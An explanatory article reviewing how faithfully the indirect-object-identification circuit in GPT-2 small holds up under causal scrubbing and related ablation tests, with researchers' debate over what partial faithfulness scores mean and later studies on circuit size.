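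Variengien's second reason fits the results less well. Ablating connections blocks the route in Variengien's example, from the induction heads to the name movers, so it should have lowered the score. Instead, it raised the median above 100 percent, and Miller and colleagues report an average close to 150 percent in their forum post. They considered ablating connections the fairest version of the test because the paper describes its circuit as a set of connections at particular positions.

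One possible explanation is that some of the closed connections feed heads that lower the logit of the right answer. For example, if the test cuts the negative name movers off from the name movers' output, the negative name movers suppress the right answer less, and the logit difference goes up. But the same effect should have raised the result of the first scrubbing run, which still reached only 50 percent.

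Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies calculate percentages. Variengien and Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided, while the box plots by Miller and colleagues show a percentage for each prompt. If the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 2, dividing the averages gives 67 percent, but averaging the separate percentages, 200 and 40, gives 120. Prompts on which the intact model's logit difference is barely above zero can produce very large percentages, and a few in Miller and colleagues' data exceeded 10,000. So the 150 percent figure is not directly comparable with Variengien's 50. The finding that ablating connections raises the score is more secure, because it compares results calculated in the same way.

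Ablating connections is also not quite the same as ablating paths. Suppose heads A and B both feed head C, which feeds D and E, and a hypothesis allows only the routes A–C–D and B–C–E. A test of connections has to keep all four, so information can also travel from A to E through C, a route that a test of paths can block. Miller and colleagues left out path-level tests because such tests often take too much computing time.

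But when there are only two prompts, the two tests give the same result for a hypothesis that is just a list of allowed connections, as the IOI diagram largely is. Any extra strictness in the first run must therefore come from how it handled MLPs that lie on several routes. Variengien describes the run only briefly and does not specify how it handled them. The second reason remains unconfirmed, and the closest available evidence is against it.

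The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. It would be 24 points instead of 37 if measured from the lower figure of 74 percent, which follows from the paper's own appendix.

### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of either run, which is surprising because *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls the IOI task the most replicated in its field. The toolkit's check on GPT-2 small compared the heads found by six search algorithms with the known classes. Such a check can confirm which heads matter, but not whether the paths between them are sufficient.

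The *ScrubID* software (Uyar, 2026) has a setting called causal scrubbing, but it replaces whole components, as ordinary activation patching does, and the published results use only activation patching. Those results are still informative because the test could replace MLPs as well as heads and required a close match on individual prompts. The IOI circuits needed an average of 124 of the model's 156 heads and MLPs to stay within 10 percent of its typical logit difference. This test was harsher than Variengien's because the replacement prompts changed the subject so that the other name became the right answer. The search was also heuristic, so smaller circuits may exist.

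Other work suggests that IOI is particularly hard to capture with a small circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* enlarged its circuits to bring their average unfaithfulness below 0.2. It reached this target for two models on three tasks, except for GPT-2 small on IOI, where even 6,000 connections, about a fifth of the model's total, were not enough.

The individual connections in the IOI circuit have held up better. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) traced which components contribute to the inputs of the circuit's heads on 100 prompts, without ablating anything. The S-inhibition heads were the strongest contributors to the name movers' queries but ranked only tenth for their keys, as the original explanation predicts. However, a component can contribute strongly without being necessary, and a correct connection can still be one of many that the model uses.

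## What a partly recovered score says about the circuit

Both scrubbing scores are well above zero, so the circuit's paths carry information that GPT-2 small uses to choose between Mary and John. But a correct explanation that leaves out many small contributions could score 50 or 22 percent, and so could one that misses a large part of the mechanism. The researchers closest to the work interpret the results differently, and one grew more pessimistic over time.

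### How the researchers read the scores

Variengien did not really know how to interpret the numbers. Variengien's best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how the model reaches a high logit difference, but that many other paths also matter and nobody has a concise way to describe them. Variengien thought the explanation was worse than its faithfulness score had suggested, but did not think the results were low enough to strongly question the paper's claims. That seems fair, since the paper had already reported that its circuit failed the hardest completeness tests. The claim that the circuit is among the best small sets is harder to support, because that would require scrubbing other sets of a similar size, and Variengien reported results only for this one.

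Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing posts, took the same results as a sign that the circuit is "importantly incomplete". Chan did not blame the paper for this, because causal scrubbing did not yet exist when the IOI work was done, and that work helped inspire it.

Chan also suspected that the circuit fits the average logit difference too closely. Let $d_M$ and $d_C$ be the logit differences of the model and the circuit on one prompt. The paper compares the averages (left), while a stricter test measures the gap on each prompt before averaging (right):

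$$\left|\mathbb{E}[d_M] - \mathbb{E}[d_C]\right| \quad \text{versus} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\,|d_M - d_C|\,\right]$$

If the model scores 5 and 2 on two prompts and the circuit scores 2 and 5, their average scores are equal, but their scores differ by 3 on each prompt. According to Chan, the IOI circuit does not do well on the stricter, per-prompt measure. Chan still preferred comparing averages for most purposes, because matching every prompt would mean explaining the noise in the model's behaviour as well as its ability to do the task. But predicting when the model will fail requires an explanation that works on individual prompts.

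A few months into the causal scrubbing work, Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote both the IOI paper and the causal scrubbing posts, regretted having been confident about what the scores mean. Shlegeris's comment mentions results "like 20% and 50%", which look like the IOI scores but refer loosely to the induction heads and the parenthesis checker. Shlegeris would have taken a score of 95 percent to suggest that an explanation was basically correct. Lower scores meant it was only partly correct, and Shlegeris could not tell whether such explanations would be good enough for making AI systems safe or too incomplete to be useful.

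Shlegeris therefore proposed that researchers use the score as a target while looking for explanations, but judge the finished explanation by what they can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or detecting which of two mechanisms the model is using. The IOI explanation has had one modest success of this kind, with prompts that repeat both names.

Shlegeris later called the IOI results mediocre and said causal scrubbing's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. These negative results led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad it did. The IOI scores were only part of the reason, since the induction head experiments had also shown that a widely accepted explanation was too simple.

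Few other researchers took up causal scrubbing. Shlegeris thought this was partly because the method is laborious and partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked on toy models, and that published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic held up well. Causal scrubbing can therefore give good results when an explanation is nearly complete, so it is harder to dismiss the low IOI scores by saying the test is impossible to pass. But GPT-2 small is a much messier network, and replacing its activations may do more incidental damage.

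### The case for a very high bar

Chan gave an example of how a high percentage can mislead. Suppose random guessing on a task gives a loss of 10 nats and the model has a loss of 2.1. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. At 2.1 nats, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of about 12 percent.) If the explanation reaches 2.6 nats, the share recovered is

$$\frac{10 - 2.6}{10 - 2.1} = \frac{7.4}{7.9} \approx 93.7\%$$

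But a model a hundred or a thousand times smaller might have a loss of 2.6 nats. The missing 6.3 percent could then include everything the large model does better than the small one.

ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, debated what this means for current language models. Ryan Greenblatt, another author of the causal scrubbing posts, and Shlegeris argued for a very high bar. On ordinary text, Shlegeris pointed out, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4 if the starting point is a model with its activations averaged out. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98 percent, measured from a baseline of simple word statistics, performs no better than GPT-3.5. Greenblatt put the necessary standard at about 99 percent, because an explanation that recovers 90 percent might cover only abilities that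 pose no danger.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the comparison with GPT-3.5 compelling but doubted that the standard needs to be so high. He thought the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 comes from a few crucial places where only GPT-4 gets the answer right. An explanation of those places could be valuable even if it accounts for little of the total loss.

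Nanda also argued that some of the lost performance may come from the ablation itself. Averaging a head's output changes the scale of the activations, which later layers normalise. Resampling can introduce information that does not belong in the prompt. If one head normally cancels part of another's output, replacing either head disrupts that cancellation.

Shlegeris didn't see why anyone should blame the ablation rather than the explanation. This objection is strong when two heads cancel, because the cancellation is part of how the model works and a complete explanation would include it. It is weaker for changes in scale, which may have nothing to do with the task. Greenblatt was open to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, or fitting a linear function to the explanation's output, before measuring performance. Either approach might correct for harmless disturbances, although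 retraining could also teach the model a new way to do the task. Nanda agreed that it would be very bad if a missing 50 percent were due to a genuinely different algorithm.

Nanda also replied that explaining an important part of a mechanism, or just the gist of it, can be useful. Nanda has praised the IOI paper on similar grounds. The paper revealed backup heads and negative heads, and the negative heads led directly to the copy suppression study that Nanda supervised. One well-documented example is enough to show that such heads exist, whatever share of the logit difference the whole circuit recovers. In a July 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda described interpretability as one useful tool among many and no longer expected it to reverse-engineer models completely.

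The copy suppression study also shows how much a score depends on how detailed the description being tested is. In the dialogue, Nanda put the share recovered for head 10.7 at 77 percent with a broad description of its function, but at only 30 to 40 percent with a more specific one. The IOI score fell similarly when Variengien specified the role of the MLPs.

### Which arguments apply to IOI

In Chan's example, loss is measured from random guessing, and even a small model gets most of the available score on ordinary text by predicting common words and basic grammar. The baseline for the IOI scores is instead a model that favors neither of two names, and general fluency doesn't help a model choose between them. So there is no reason to assume that a much smaller model would reach 50 percent.

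The argument about dangerous abilities has little force here either, since IOI is an easy task that GPT-2 small already does almost perfectly. But this also limits what any IOI explanation can show because, as Chan pointed out, explaining a behaviour of older models is weak evidence that researchers can explain behaviours that only the most capable models have.

Here too, percentages need to be translated into behaviour. A logit difference is the logarithm of the odds between the two names, so halving it takes the square root of the odds. In Variengien's first run, the odds in favour of "Mary" fell from about 40:1 to about 6:1.

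The scores would also look different on a scale based on loss. If the model had to choose between only the two names, its loss on a prompt with logit difference $d$ would be

$$L(d) = \ln\left(1 + e^{-d}\right)$$

A baseline that gives each name a probability of 50 percent has a loss of 0.69. If the logit differences follow bell curves with the averages and spreads that Variengien reported, the average loss is about 0.04 for the intact model, 0.42 for the first run and 0.74 for the second. The first run would then recover about 42 percent of the loss, and the second would do slightly worse than the baseline. These estimates are rough, but as with the parenthesis checker, the loss is high because the scrubbed model sometimes gives the wrong answer a high probability.

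The missing half of the logit difference could also come from a different algorithm. We can't tell from either score whether it comes from one other mechanism or from thousands of small contributions. Recovering 50 percent of the logit difference also doesn't mean that the explanation covers 50 percent of the mechanism, because the effects of the circuit's parts don't simply add up. If two paths only work together, leaving one out of the explanation loses the contribution of both.

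### What the circuit leaves out

More recent experiments give some idea of what is missing. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts that the standard explanation of it cannot handle. The DoubleIO prompts add a few words such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. A model that simply discards repeated names would have none left to output. The TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time, so a model that suppresses the most repeated name should choose John. The team ran 200 prompts of each type and isolated the circuit with mean ablation, as Wang and colleagues did.

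| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.484 | 3.119 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 259% |

The model still gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on the new prompts, though by a smaller margin. The circuit's logit difference hardly falls, and on TripleIO it is more than twice the model's.

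Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the intact model, the second "Mary" also counts as a repeated name, and S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between that word and the second "John" (S2). In the isolated circuit, the test replaces the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with averages at every position except S2, so these heads can pass on information only from there. Head 8.6 therefore attends mainly to "John", and the name movers avoid that name. In effect, the choice of which positions to ablate determines which name the circuit discards. Variengien's hypothesis also tied these heads to particular positions, so causal scrubbing would probably have the same problem on these prompts.

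The team then searched for new circuits for the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. These included every head in the original circuit and shared 92 and 85 percent of their connections with it, respectively. The additions were connections from the extra words in the prompt. This overlap supports the original list of heads, but the result also shows that the explanation omits how the model chooses between two repeated names. The original prompts repeat only one name, so this omission can't account for much of the logit difference missing from Variengien's runs.

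For ordinary IOI prompts, the way the score grows with circuit size is a better guide. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both were made by training the original model further on a billion tokens of web text. The standard version was trained in the ordinary way, while the robust version was also trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Both still chose the right name on more than 99 percent of IOI prompts.

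Elimadi ranked the 32,491 connections between the model's components by their estimated effect. The test kept the top-ranked connections and replaced the signals on the rest with signals from a prompt with the two names exchanged. This is not causal scrubbing, and its scores use a different scale. A score of 0 is the score of a model that runs entirely on the exchanged prompt and so gives the wrong name a higher logit. If exchanging the names simply reverses the logit difference, a score of $F$ corresponds to $2F - 1$ times the intact model's logit difference. The second column below uses this approximation.

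| Score | Approximate share of logit difference | Connections needed, standard version | Connections needed, robust version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 60% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 70% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 80% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 90% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

In Elimadi's tests of the standard version, about 3 percent of the model's connections preserve more than half of the logit difference, but preserving 90 percent of it takes up to half of all the connections. This fits Variengien's guess that a small set of paths contributes a large part of the effect while many others contribute a little. The true requirements may be lower, because Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, roughly doubling each time. The ranking method is also imperfect, and a better search might find smaller circuits.

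The robust version suggests that the task itself does not require so many connections, since 2,000 were enough for a score of 95 percent. A long tail of small contributions may instead come from ordinary training, and some of those contributions may relate to the content of the sentence. The IOI researchers suggested that a person's name becomes more plausible than "a dog" if John gives "a kiss" rather than "a bone", and that additional components probably handle this sort of information.

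### Causal scrubbing as a standard

Some researchers still treat causal scrubbing as the standard to aim for, even when their circuits don't meet it. To avoid sprawling circuits, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025) trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The circuits they found for simple coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit, which determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

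Gao and colleagues tested these circuits with mean ablation and acknowledged that the circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. Swapping activations that supposedly mean the same thing was harmless for only some tasks. Replacing the activations of supposedly irrelevant parts with values from random text was also much harder to get right than replacing them with averages. They concluded that full confidence in a circuit will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

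Gao and colleagues nevertheless defended mean ablation as a reasonable substitute. They argued that unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also removed each circuit from the intact model and found that performance collapsed, which shows that the circuits are necessary. The IOI results give some reason to doubt the argument about unusual activations, because mean ablation made the circuit score far higher than the model on the DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. But the IOI averages came from closely matched prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged over their models' general training data, which preserves less information about the task.

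They also found that swapping activations between paired prompts is a much easier test to pass than mean ablation, because the swap preserves anything the two prompts have in common. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so the test does not detect the part of the circuit that copies it. Variengien's partner prompts share their template with the real prompts, so every path in the scrubbed model still carried the original sentence structure. The 50 and 22 percent scores therefore measure only how well the circuit carries the information that differs between the two prompts, which is mainly the names.
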